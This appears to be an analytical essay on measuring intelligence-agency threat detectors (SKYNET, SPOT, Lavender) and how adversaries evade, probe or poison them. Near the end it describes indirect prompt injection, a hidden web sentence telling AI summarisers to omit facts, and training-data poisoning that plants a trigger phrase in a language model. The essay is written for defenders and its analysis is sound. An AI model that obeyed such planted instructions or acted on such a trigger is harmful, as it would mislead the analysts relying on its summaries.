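Officials have to estimate the loss from an attack themselves before they can apply the rule. If they put it at a million units instead of 1,000, the rule justifies even surveillance at a probability of 0.01%, and almost any search looks worthwhile. But *C* has to include the leads that investigators drop while they chase false ones. Thousands of extra alerts would hardly have helped the one FBI agent who was looking for the future hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar in August 2001. *C* also has to include the harm to the person under suspicion, which doesn't appear in any agency's budget.

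A detector's score is also not automatically a probability. Developers often train on samples in which threats are much more common than in reality, because a model learns little from a handful of threats among millions of harmless records. Suppose half the training cases were threats, and a score of 0.75 correctly meant a 75% chance of a threat in that sample, or odds of three to one. Where only one case in 100,000 is a threat, the same evidence gives odds of about three to 100,000. An analyst who still reads the score as a 75% chance of a threat overestimates the probability by a factor of about 25,000.

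### The threats nobody counts

The recall of 90% in the example is known only because the example is invented. In practice, agencies rarely investigate cases that raise no alert, so the 10 missed threats would stay hidden among almost 10 million other records.

Checking a random sample of unflagged records works for malware, where misses may be fairly common, but not here, where they are rare. If analysts opened 10,000 unflagged records, they would have about a 1% chance of finding one of the 10 misses. Finding none would prove little, because they would more likely than not find none even if the detector had missed 500 threats.

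Treating every unflagged case as harmless counts the detector's misses as correct answers and pushes its measured recall towards 100%. If developers retrain the detector on those labels, they also teach it to classify people like the ones it missed as harmless.

Agencies can instead check whether the detector had flagged threats that came to light in other ways, such as through a tip-off. This is a fairer test, but it covers only the kinds of threat that somebody eventually discovers. Testers can also plant artificial cases, but these measure recall only for the threats the testers think to imitate.

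### SKYNET: seven phones and 55 million

The NSA faced these problems when it searched Pakistani phone records for couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It looked for people whose phone records resembled those of couriers, for example because they travelled unusually often, rather than following calls from known suspects. Leaked slides from the NSA's *SKYNET* presentation show how the agency tested this method.

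The agency knew of seven phones used by couriers. Its analysts set one aside, trained a model to distinguish the other six from 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, and checked whether the model could find the one they had set aside. They repeated this for each of the seven. They assumed that the random phones belonged to innocent people, which is reasonable when couriers are so rare.

The analysts first compared each phone with the average of the known couriers. A threshold that found half the couriers also flagged at least 20% of the other phones. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, cut this false alarm rate to 0.18%. The analysts then added training examples from phones in intelligence reports that mentioned couriers, and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%. The model missed half the couriers at both rates.

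Later press coverage confused the two rates. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* applied the 0.18% rate to the 55 million phones in the records and got about 99,000 false positives. SiliconANGLE (2016), relaying an article in Ars Technica, paired the 99,000 figure with the 0.008% rate, which would produce 4,400.

Even 4,400 false alerts could far outnumber the real ones. If Pakistan had 100 courier phones, the better model would find 50, and its precision would be about 1%. With 1,000 courier phones, its precision would be about 10%. The slides don't include an estimate of the number of courier phones, so nobody can calculate the model's precision from them.

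The test was also very small. A false-positive rate of 0.008% among 100,000 phones means eight phones were wrongly flagged. There were only seven couriers to find, and finding about half of them is consistent with a true recall of roughly 20% to 80%.

The NSA then ran its models on all 55 million phones. It had no correct answers to check the results against, so it counted how many of the highest-scoring phones it was already monitoring. The better model's top 100 included six monitored phones, compared with 0.13 expected by chance. That 46-fold improvement is the best evidence in the slides that the method could help with triage.

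It is weaker evidence that the method found couriers, because the agency may have been monitoring a phone for some other reason or by mistake. The other 94 phones had no label. The extra training examples came from the agency's own reports, after analysts had kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so adding them may have led the model to reproduce the agency's existing suspicions.

For example, SiliconANGLE reported that the system wrongly labelled Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as a suspect because he regularly travelled to conflict areas to report on terrorism. A second test based on his contacts might well have flagged him again, since reporters who cover militants often have to talk to them.

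The dispute is also about what the agency did with the results. A summary of another set of slides, ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), lists "analytic triage" as a step alongside the automated analysis, which suggests that analysts treated the output as leads. The agency called its findings preliminary. Popular Science points out that the slides might date from 2011 or 2012 and that the NSA may since have refined or abandoned the method. The slides cannot show how many innocent people the method harmed.

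### SPOT and Quiet Skies: arrests as a substitute for threats

A much larger set of results comes from American airports, where a screening programme relied on human observers but had the same base-rate problem. Under SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gave passengers points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers who scored above a threshold were searched and questioned.

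For its report *Aviation Security* (2013), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined two years of data from 49 airports. Officers had picked out about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They referred 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, so 99.4% of those picked out were not arrested. At the Transportation Security Administration's average of 13 minutes each, the extra screening took about 13,000 hours.

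Those figures do not give SPOT's precision for terrorism. The six recorded reasons for arrest included drugs, outstanding warrants and false documents, but not terrorism. Air marshals forwarded 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to check for terrorist links, but TSA officials told GAO that they rarely, if ever, learned the outcomes. TSA had no way of knowing whether the 61,000 included no terrorists or several.

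The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs TSA, had better evidence in SPOT's favour. Its 2011 study compared about 23,000 passengers chosen by SPOT with 72,000 chosen at random, and found substantially more "high-risk" passengers in the SPOT group. This was the right kind of comparison because it tested whether SPOT did better than chance.

The officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and which had been chosen by SPOT. Some airports left apparently low-risk people out of the random group, and at one airport officers called out numbers that felt random to them. These departures from the plan could have biased the comparison, though not necessarily in SPOT's favour. Leaving out low-risk people, for instance, would tend to make SPOT's advantage look smaller. DHS considered the flaws minor and called GAO's own analysis misleading. GAO replied that it had largely reproduced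 the study's results and that it objected to the data behind them.

Even without its flaws, the study could not have shown what share of terrorists the method would detect. It counted people as "high-risk" if they carried false documents or serious prohibited items, or were arrested, and these offences are much more common than terrorism. A smuggler may be nervous at a checkpoint for reasons that do not apply to a terrorist who is calm and has valid papers.

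GAO also reviewed research covering more than 400 studies of lie detection, which found that people who relied on behaviour were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If that rate held equally for liars and truthful people, a suspicion would multiply the odds that someone was lying by only 1.2. An alert from the detector in the running example multiplies the odds of a threat by 900. On this evidence, SPOT's main weakness was its signals, and changing the threshold would not have made them more informative.

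TSA's Quiet Skies programme left even less to analyse. It began in 2012 and gave extra screening to passengers unknown to TSA who might pose a higher risk. From 2018, air marshals also watched some of them in flight, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*. In a 2020 audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General found that TSA had not developed goals and measures to show whether the programme worked.

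The audit found that Quiet Skies led to a single passenger being denied travel between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, according to The Points Guy's *TSA Quiet Skies under fire*. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the programme in June 2025. She said it had cost roughly $200 million a year without stopping one terrorist attack, according to The Denver Gazette's *DHS shutters TSA Quiet Skies program that let government surveil airline passengers* (2025).

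Her figure is little help in judging the alerts. If no attacker boarded a flight in those years, a perfect detector would also have stopped no attacks. A programme might also deter people, who can't be counted. The stronger argument for closing Quiet Skies was that after eight years TSA still could not show that it did any good.

### Lavender: what 90% accuracy meant

A reported Israeli system called Lavender has by far the highest published success rate of these programmes, and mistakes in its use could be fatal. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the army used the system to score nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that people with high scores became potential targets for air strikes.

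About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified 90% of them as affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved its sweeping use. The sources called this 90% accuracy, but because the sample contained only people the system had selected, the figure estimates precision and does not measure recall.

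A precision of 90% is plausible for Lavender, though it would not be for a search of the general public in a peaceful country. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, and the army wanted to find tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters. If 1% of the people examined were real members, the detector in the running example would also reach 90%, as the first row of the table shows, so Lavender could have reached it without being better than that detector.

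The sample was large enough to give a rough answer. A sample of 300 people, for example, would have a margin of error of three to four percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is how the checkers decided who belonged to Hamas. One source told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used a similarly loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

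The army also reportedly changed the threshold. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but an officer who had used it said that the number depended on where the army set the threshold. On days without enough targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Lowering a threshold usually brings in weaker cases, so a 90% result from the original sample would not carry over. Even at 90%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been errors. The real figure could have been considerably higher, and it would still exclude relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on people the system had identified correctly.

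A shortage of targets for the air force is also a bad reason to lower a threshold, because it doesn't change how much harm a mistake or a miss would do. Under the cost rule, the army should act on weaker evidence only if a mistake has become less harmful or a miss more harmful.

The Israeli army disputes this account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently verify every target. It did not publish a different error rate.

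Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) casts some doubt on the denial. It cites a 2023 presentation in which an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but it could not document when the army used its digital tools in Gaza or how far officers combined them with other intelligence.

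The tool in the presentation used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers have some confirmed members of a group and a large population whose status they do not know. This is a sensible response to missing labels because developers do not have to assume that every unknown person is innocent. But the labels are still missing, so unless somebody investigates a sample of the people with low scores, the developers have to estimate recall from assumptions about how the confirmed members differ from the undiscovered ones.

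Errors matter during use as well as in the first test. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model once it was in use. Without one, the army could not have known whether the 90% figure still held a month later.

### The missing measurements

A language model that reads messages may find innocent explanations that don't show up in phone records. But as of October 2026, no intelligence agency appears to have published a false-alert rate for a language model that sorts leads. To raise the running example's precision to 50% without losing any real threats, such a model would have to dismiss 9,910 of the 10,000 false alerts.

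To show that any of these tools worked, an agency would have to define what counts as a threat before looking at the results. It would then report how many cases it examined, how many alerts it got at each threshold, and how many of those alerts turned out to be real, false or unresolved. Precision can look high or low depending on how the agency counts the unresolved ones. Police and other agencies would have to send back the outcomes that TSA never received.

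To estimate recall, the agency would need the scores that people had before it discovered by other means that they were threats. It should also investigate a sample of cases just below the threshold, where misses are more likely than in the population as a whole. About 100 known threats, rather than the seven that the NSA had, would be enough to estimate recall to within ten percentage points, if they resembled the undiscovered ones.

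An agency would have to compare the alerts with the leads its analysts already get from informants, tip-offs and links to known suspects. It could mix both kinds in one queue, hide where each came from, and count how many real threats analysts found from each source per hundred hours of work. If 1% of the alerts were real, they would be worth having only if they produced more real threats per hour than the ordinary leads.

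## How adversaries find and cross a detector's decision boundary

A detector's recall holds only while the people it looks for keep behaving like those in its training data. Someone who works out what raises an alert can change their behaviour until their case crosses the decision boundary, which researchers call evasion. The agency then gets one fewer alert and cannot tell whether the threat has gone away or become harder to see.

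How hard it is to evade a detector depends on what the adversary knows about it. An adversary may have the whole model, have trained an imitation of it, or know only which of their past attempts raised an alert.

### A toy detector with two inputs

A hypothetical detector looks for ships passing smuggled cargo to each other at sea. It uses two measurements: *a*, the hours a ship spends with its location transmitter off, and *b*, the hours it spends stopped in open water. It raises an alert when the score, 2*a* + *b*, is at least 11. A smuggler would like five hours of each, which gives a score of 15.

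If he has the full model, he can calculate the answer from the formula. He needs to lose slightly more than four points. Each hour with the transmitter off counts for two points and each hour of stopping counts for one, so he can cut *a* to just under three hours or *b* to just under one. If he values all hours equally, he cuts *a*, because he gives up about two hours instead of four. If an hour with the transmitter off is worth three times as much to him as an hour of stopping, he cuts *b*.

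Now suppose he knows only that a trip with five hours of each raised an alert and a trip with one hour of each did not. He tries the halfway point, then keeps halving the stretch that must contain the boundary:

| Trip | *a* and *b* (hours each) | Score (hidden from him) | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.5 | 10.5 | No |
| 4 | 3.75 | 11.25 | Yes |

After ten trips, the remaining stretch is 1/1,024 of the original four hours, or about 14 seconds, around 3 hours 40 minutes. He then keeps *a* at five hours, varies only *b*, and after ten more trips finds the boundary at one hour of stopping. Two points fix a straight line, so he now knows the whole boundary, and he can work out from it that one hour with the transmitter off counts as much as two hours of stopping.

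He could also train a substitute, a model of his own that imitates the detector. He would collect records of ships that patrols did and did not stop, fit a model to them, and test thousands of imaginary trips on it without sending out a ship. But the imitation may be slightly wrong. If it puts the threshold at 11.5, a trip that scores 11.2 looks safe but raises a real alert. A careful smuggler would therefore aim for a score of about 9, which requires another hour of transmitter time.

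Detectors in actual use have many more inputs and curved boundaries, so two points do not reveal the whole boundary. But a smuggler only needs to find one affordable trip that the detector does not flag.

### What the theory proves

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many tries an adversary needs to find a case that the detector doesn't flag and that stays close to his preferred plan. He can submit any case, but he learns only whether the detector flags it. He starts with one flagged and one unflagged case, and he knows how much worse each change would make his plan.

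They proved two results about linear detectors, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, as the ship detector does. When the inputs are continuous quantities such as hours, the adversary can get as close as he likes to the least burdensome evasion. The number of tries grows polynomially with the number of inputs, so it stays manageable. He uses halving searches to estimate the weight of each input, then changes the one input that lowers the score most relative to the burden of changing it.

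When the inputs are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word appears in an email, the adversary can't find the boundary by repeatedly halving a range of values. Lowd and Meek showed that even finding out whether a particular input ever matters is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of inputs grows. But if all changes are equally hard to make, the adversary can, without knowing which inputs matter, find an evasion in a manageable number of tries that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes.

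They tried this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The search could not start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. When it did start, the disguised message usually changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and never more than 50% more. Disguises typically changed between 10 and 34 words. Finding one typically took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and on how many words the adversary was willing to try.

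Lowd and Meek's detector stays the same while the adversary studies it. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the defender anticipates how the adversary will respond. The defender, called Jury, publishes a classifier. The adversary, called Contestant, knows the classifier and can change his features before Jury judges him. He does so only if he gains more from a better verdict than he loses by making the change. Jury should therefore choose the classifier that will be most accurate after Contestant has adapted to it.

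In the toy case, suppose that ships with a natural score of 11 or more are smugglers, that escaping an alert is worth five units to any captain, and that lowering the score by one point costs one unit. If the threshold is 11, any smuggler with a natural score below 16 will get below it. The agency does better with a threshold of 6, because getting below it would cost even a smuggler who scores 11 more than five units. Honest captains who score between 6 and 11 can get below the new threshold for less than five units, and in the theory they do, so Jury's verdicts are correct again.

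That remedy suits school admissions, the example Hardt and colleagues use, much better than it suits intelligence. Honest captains do not know that a secret detector exists, so they will not adjust to it. All those with a natural score between 6 and 11 will trigger alerts, and when real smugglers are rare, these false alarms could overwhelm the analysts.

Hardt and colleagues also showed that Jury can efficiently compute a nearly optimal classifier when the costs of changing have a fairly simple structure. For general costs, even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the general problem as intractable. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little and the estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong. An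 intelligence agency would have to estimate what it costs a foreign spy to change his habits, which is much harder than estimating what it costs a spammer to remove a link.

Agencies tend to rely on secrecy instead. Hardt and colleagues consider this fragile because details leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions, though they accept that some classifiers may work only if they stay secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses another problem with secrecy. An agency that hides its classifier does not know what adversaries believe about it, so it cannot predict how they will adapt. If the agency designs its defence for perfectly informed adversaries, even small errors in their beliefs can make that defence fail completely.

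### Few probes and little feedback

The main objection to applying this theory to intelligence is that spies and terrorists cannot experiment as spammers do. A spammer can open an account and see which of his messages get through. A spy does not see the alert that his travel records raise, and the agency may watch him for a year without giving any sign. Each probe also exposes a person to arrest, so making 9,000 probes is not feasible. Lowd and Meek left open what an adversary can learn just by watching when test queries are impractical.

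*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) describes a method that needs very few probes. It examines the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed in 1999. CAPS scored passengers on their ticket-buying history and flagged a small percentage on each flight for extra attention. The profile was secret, but passengers could tell they had been flagged when staff unpacked their bags or questioned them.

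A terrorist group could therefore send its members on harmless flights, note who was never singled out, and choose one of those people for the attack. The group would only have to find a member who was already on the safe side of the boundary, without learning what the profile contained or changing anyone's behaviour.

Chakrabarti and Strauss calculated how this would affect an airport that could search 8% of passengers thoroughly. They assumed that a thorough search catches 75% of armed attackers and ordinary screening catches 25%. If the airport chose all 8% at random, it would catch 29% of attackers. If it chose 6% by profile and 2% at random, it would catch only 26% of attackers whom the profile never flags.

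The gap of three percentage points is small, and the catch rates were guesses. But probing has a much larger effect on the profile's own performance. On the same assumptions, a profile that flagged half of all attackers who had not probed it would lead to the arrest of 51% of them, so successful probing would cut the catch rate roughly in half.

In simulations, a passenger-screening profile did worse than random selection once a terrorist group required four flights without being flagged before an attack. After six such flights, the profile was no help. Making it more accurate hardly changed this. A terrorist group can easily manage six flights, so the limited number of probes available to it offers less protection than it first appears.

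The lack of feedback protects agencies better, because the method works only if people can tell when the system has flagged them. Most intelligence alerts have no visible effect, but some lead to a refused visa, a long interview at a border or the arrest of a contact. Suppose one alert in five has a consequence that the person notices. Someone flagged on every trip would still have about an 11% chance of completing ten trips undisturbed, so a run of quiet trips is much weaker evidence of not being flagged than it was at the airport. A foreign intelligence service that can wait for years can gather such evidence more easily than a terrorist cell.

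Probing can also discourage attackers. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, describe a lone terrorist who will attack only if he has at least a 25% chance of success. The system has a 60% chance of selecting him for a thorough search, which would stop him 85% of the time, while ordinary screening would stop him 20% of the time. Without probing, he estimates his chance of success at 41% and attacks. If he probes first, he gives up whenever the system selects him, because his chance of success would be 15%. The overall chance of a successful attack therefore falls to 32%.

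This result depends on the terrorist being alone. If he has one partner with the same odds, and the system assesses the two independently, the chance that it clears at least one of them is 64%. The chance of a successful attack is then 51%, which is higher than if nobody had probed. Martonosi and Barnett reply that groups are limited in size and that intelligence services may recognise the links between members. If identifying one member exposes the others, a probe could end the group's whole operation. So the method's success depends mainly on how well the agency connects its information about people, which is the kind of work Jonas and Harper wanted agencies to improve.

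The attacks of 11 September 2001 fit both accounts. The hijackers had made trial flights, and the profile selected six of the 19. But the searches at the time did not look for the box cutters they carried, so even those six got on board. Identifying the right person is of little use if the check that follows cannot find anything.

### Patterns, tyres and image recognition

To fool image recognition, an adversary has to change how an object looks to a distant camera that someone else controls. Den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, pasted computer-generated patterns onto aircraft in aerial images. Patterns much smaller than an aircraft could hide all of it from the detector, and one pattern worked on several types of plane. Random patterns of similar size had a much smaller effect. The researchers left it to later work to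 test whether physical patterns would hide real aircraft and whether the patterns would fool detectors other than the ones used to design them. An adversary who has only a substitute model would need patterns that also fool the detector actually in use.

Researchers later experimented outdoors with cars. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to hide cars from an aerial detector with printed patterns on their roofs or on the ground around them. Woo and Lee (2026) describe the same kind of attack in more detail in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Their attacker has the full model, so the results are an upper limit on what a less informed attacker could do.

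A computer program designs the pattern using the same reasoning that the smuggler applies to his formula. The detector gives each part of a picture a score for how likely it is to contain an object. The program pastes a pattern onto pictures of cars, finds the highest score, and repeatedly adjusts the pattern to lower that score. It also avoids very abrupt changes of colour and colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

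In digitally altered pictures, a pattern on the roof cut the detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of how well it finds objects, from 56% to 6%. A random pattern in the same place cut it to 20%, so much of the drop came from just covering the roof with something unfamiliar, which requires no knowledge of the model.

The outdoor tests used printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, with pictures taken from a height of 40 metres or from a drone at 60 metres. In a side street, the roof patterns reduced the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its usual level. In a car park, the detector's confidence for one car with a pattern was still 75% of its usual level. Strips laid around the car had lowered confidence most in the altered pictures, but they did worse than roof patterns in the street. Woo and Lee suggest that small changes in camera angle and placement weakened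 the effect. Their table of outdoor results cites Du and colleagues, so the two papers may describe the same tests.

Lower confidence causes a missed car only if the score falls below the agency's alert threshold. If the detector would normally give a car 0.9 and the pattern cuts that to a quarter, the new score is about 0.23. An agency with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the car, while one with a threshold of 0.2 would still get an alert, along with many more false alarms. The printed sheet would also be too small to show a detailed pattern in a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, because it would fill only about four pixels by three.

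The best-known possible wartime case is much cruder. In autumn 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres spread over their wings. A NATO military official told CNN that the alliance believed the tyres were meant to protect the planes against drones, but did not know whether they would work. A researcher who tracks aircraft suggested that the tyres could stop fragments from an explosion overhead.

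A year later, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation at a public discussion of AI. She said that if someone puts tyres on top of a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented this as US military confirmation of Russia's purpose. By then, Ukraine had missiles that compare sensor images with stored images of targets. But Moore's quoted remarks do not mention Russia. They are useful evidence that tyres can confuse computer vision models, but she did not say how she knew what the Russians intended or whether a missile had ever missed because of tyres.

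On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones launched from inside Russia attacked several air bases. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) reports that they destroyed an estimated 11 strategic bombers. UNITED24 Media's *Tire Covers Didn't Save Them* quoted a Ukrainian air force spokesman as saying that everyone had "had a laugh about the tire covers". He was dismissing the tyres as armour, since his main point was that even a small explosion can pierce an aircraft's thin metal skin. As a Ukrainian spokesman, he also had an interest in mocking them.

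Operation Spider's Web was a poor test of whether tyres hide planes from AI. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) describes drones landing on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance planes, one with tyres on its wings. The video feeds then cut out, and no footage shows the damage. AI, a human pilot or both may have guided the drones to their targets. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukraine had trained the drones' AI on old Russian planes in museums. If those planes had no tyres on them and AI steered the drones, the attack might show that tyres fail to hide a plane from a model that wasn't trained on them.

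Russian commanders cannot learn much from the attack either, because they cannot tell whether a machine failed to recognise the surviving planes or the Ukrainians never aimed at them.

### Text planted for a machine to read

An adversary can influence what a document-summarising tool writes by controlling some of what it reads, even though such a tool has no single decision boundary to cross. Suppose an agency uses a language model to summarise public information about a shipping firm that secretly works for a foreign navy. The navy's intelligence service could add a sentence to the firm's website, in a place human visitors are unlikely to notice, telling any AI that reads the page to leave out the firm's new vessels. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the agency's request and the website's text as one sequence of words, and may treat a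 sentence from the website as part of the request.

Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, and filters can remove some of them. Planted claims are harder to filter because they look like ordinary news. The same service could set up a dozen local news sites that all report that the new vessels carry grain. An analyst who reads all twelve articles may notice that they share phrases or that every site is a month old, but those clues are lost if the analyst reads only a summary saying "multiple outlets report that the vessels carry grain."

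The objection about scarce probes is weak here because a foreign service can often rent the same commercial models that agencies such as the NSA want to use, or something close to them. It can then privately test thousands of versions of a web page until the model produces the summary it wants. A rented model is a much better substitute for the real target than anything the smuggler could build from patrol records.

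The service still has to guess what the agency asks the model to do, which other documents the model reads alongside the service's own, and what the agency filters out. An instruction that works when the model reads a page alone may fail when it reads that page among fifty others. The service also never sees the finished summary, so it cannot easily find out whether the instruction worked.

### Poisoned training data

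Planted text affects a model when the model processes it. An adversary can also act earlier, by getting false or misleading examples into a model's training data. Removing a web page that contained those examples will not repair a model that has already learned from them. Someone has to find the bad examples and retrain the model without them.

The ship detector shows why rare threats make this easier. Suppose 1,000 harmless ships have an average score of 5, six known smugglers have an average score of 17, and the agency sets its threshold halfway between the two averages, at 11. An adversary could send out 100 ships that carry nothing illegal but behave oddly enough to score 16. If patrols inspect them and record them as harmless, the harmless average rises to 6 and the threshold to 11.5.

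The smuggler could move the threshold twice as far by letting patrols catch one decoy ship as by adding 100 false examples to the harmless ships. If the decoy scores 31, the average score for known smugglers rises to 19 and the threshold rises to 12.

Most training methods used in practice are less crude than this, and many limit the influence of extreme cases. But the imbalance remains wherever an agency has only a few confirmed threats. The NSA knew of seven phones that belonged to couriers when it built the SKYNET models, so adding one decoy phone would have made the decoy an eighth of its confirmed examples. An adversary would first have to know which evidence the agency was using and persuade it to accept the decoy as genuine, a traditional task for a double agent.

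Language models are open to another version of this attack because much of their training text comes from the public internet. An adversary can publish documents that pair a rare phrase with a particular kind of answer. A model that learns the connection behaves normally until the phrase appears. Testers who do not know the phrase are unlikely to use it, so the model can do well on every ordinary test and still contain the flaw. In an attack on an intelligence agency, the phrase could be the name of a front company that only the adversary has reason to use.

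### Measuring evasion

An agency could start by looking for signs of evasion in its own scores. The number of honest ships should fall smoothly as scores rise. Suppose the threshold is 11, and 200 ships score between 8 and 9, 180 between 9 and 10, and 220 between 10 and 11, where the trend predicts about 160. The operators of the 60 extra ships may have learned where the threshold is, though some of them may be honest and tired of being stopped.

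To check, the agency could quietly lower the threshold to 9 for a randomly chosen half of the ships. If the cluster later moves below 9 in that half only, somebody is learning from the outcomes. The agency could also infer how much feedback adversaries are getting from how long the cluster takes to move.

Random searches like those under CAPS also help, at least for smuggled goods and false papers, which may be common enough to turn up in a random sample. If searchers find more of these over time among people with low scores, while total smuggling stays the same, the profile is probably missing more people who have adapted to it.

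When a defector exposes a spy, the agency could reconstruct the spy's detector score for each month of his career. If the score was always low, the detector missed this kind of spy from the start. A high score that fell while he was still active suggests evasion, especially if he or his handlers can explain why he changed his habits. Only the second kind of case should count as a successful evasion, and an agency that counts both will attribute weaknesses in its own model to the skill of its adversaries.

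An agency can recheck its past summaries for the effects of planted text. When it discovers that a group of websites belongs to a foreign intelligence service, it could rerun the model without those sites for every summary that drew on them and count how many of the main conclusions change. Staff who play the adversary can add to these figures. Agencies have good reason to keep these results secret, since a published evasion rate would give adversaries feedback they now lack. An inspector general with access to the files could still check whether the agency had calculated an evasion rate.

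## What happens when adversaries change faster than models are retrained

An agency that discovers an evasion can retrain its model on the new cases, and the adversary can then look for another way past it. Who is ahead depends on how long each side takes. But detectors also get worse even when nobody is trying to evade them, and an agency that misjudges why its detector got worse may choose the wrong fix.

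### Why a detector gets worse

Concept drift is a change over time in the patterns that a model learned from, which makes its rules less accurate. The hypothetical ship detector raises an alert at a score of 11, and every hour stopped in open water adds a point. If a port becomes so congested that harmless ships wait offshore for 12 hours, the detector will flag them all. The agency can correct this ordinary drift with its many records of harmless ships.

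If smugglers learn to keep their transmitters on, the agency gets fewer alerts about them. To correct that, it needs examples of the smugglers it is now missing.

A model can also fail when it is used in conditions it was not trained on. The ship detector would raise false alarms about fishing boats from the first day, because the boats stop in open water to work. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a real failure of this kind in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program did well when its sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it had to find several missiles using a different sensor that viewed them from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time.

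The program still reported 90% confidence. A threshold that sends only uncertain cases to a person would have missed most of these errors. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and nothing in his account suggests that an enemy had interfered or the model was out of date. *The Battle with Data*, an article for military planners, recommends tracking how current a system's training is. That would help with drift, but the Air Force would also have needed a record of the angles in its training images.

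Adversaries can benefit from such weaknesses without studying the model. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeats, the Pentagon's Maven system identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In the same figures, Maven's accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A commander who moves his launchers in fog may benefit from this drop even if he doesn't know Maven exists.

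### A simple race

Suppose an adversary needs *a* days after each update to find an evasion, and the agency retrains its model every *r* days. The adversary can use the evasion from day *a* until the next update, so the detector is exposed for this share of the time:

exposed share = 1 − a/r

If *a* is larger than *r*, the share of time the adversary can evade the detector is zero, because the model changes before the adversary finds a way past it. If the adversary needs 30 days to find a way past the model and the agency retrains every 90 days, the share is 67%. If the agency starts retraining every 30 days but the adversary now needs only seven, the share rises to 77%, because the adversary has become more than four times as fast while the agency retrains only three times as often.

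| Adversary needs | Retraining every 90 days | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 days | 92% | 77% | 0% |
| 1 day | 99% | 97% | 86% |

An exposed detector still catches people who have not found the evasion, so these figures are not the share of threats it misses.

The formula assumes that retraining closes the gap. It generally does so only if the new training data include cases that evaded the old model, labeled as threats. If nobody has discovered those cases, the model learns from the same threats as before, and the missed cases may be labeled harmless in its training data.

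The calculation must therefore also include *d*, the number of days between the first use of an evasion and the day the agency has a correctly labelled example. Even an agency that retrained as soon as it had the example would be exposed for *d* out of every *a* + *d* days. If *a* is 7 and *d* is 60, that is 90% of the time. An agency that retrained every 30 days would find the evasion on day 67 and close it on day 90, so it would be exposed for 83 days out of 90, or 92%.

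Replacing monthly updates with instant ones would thus lower the share by about two percentage points. Finding each evasion within a week and retraining at once would lower it to 50%. An agency that is slow to discover evasions has little to gain from buying faster computers.

### How quickly malware detectors decline

Researchers have measured this problem best in malware detection, where they can date millions of files and use antivirus verdicts as labels. Malware developers often adapt quickly. According to research that *Trident* (2026) cites, they submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal, which scans a file with many antivirus products, and revise the code until none of them flags it.

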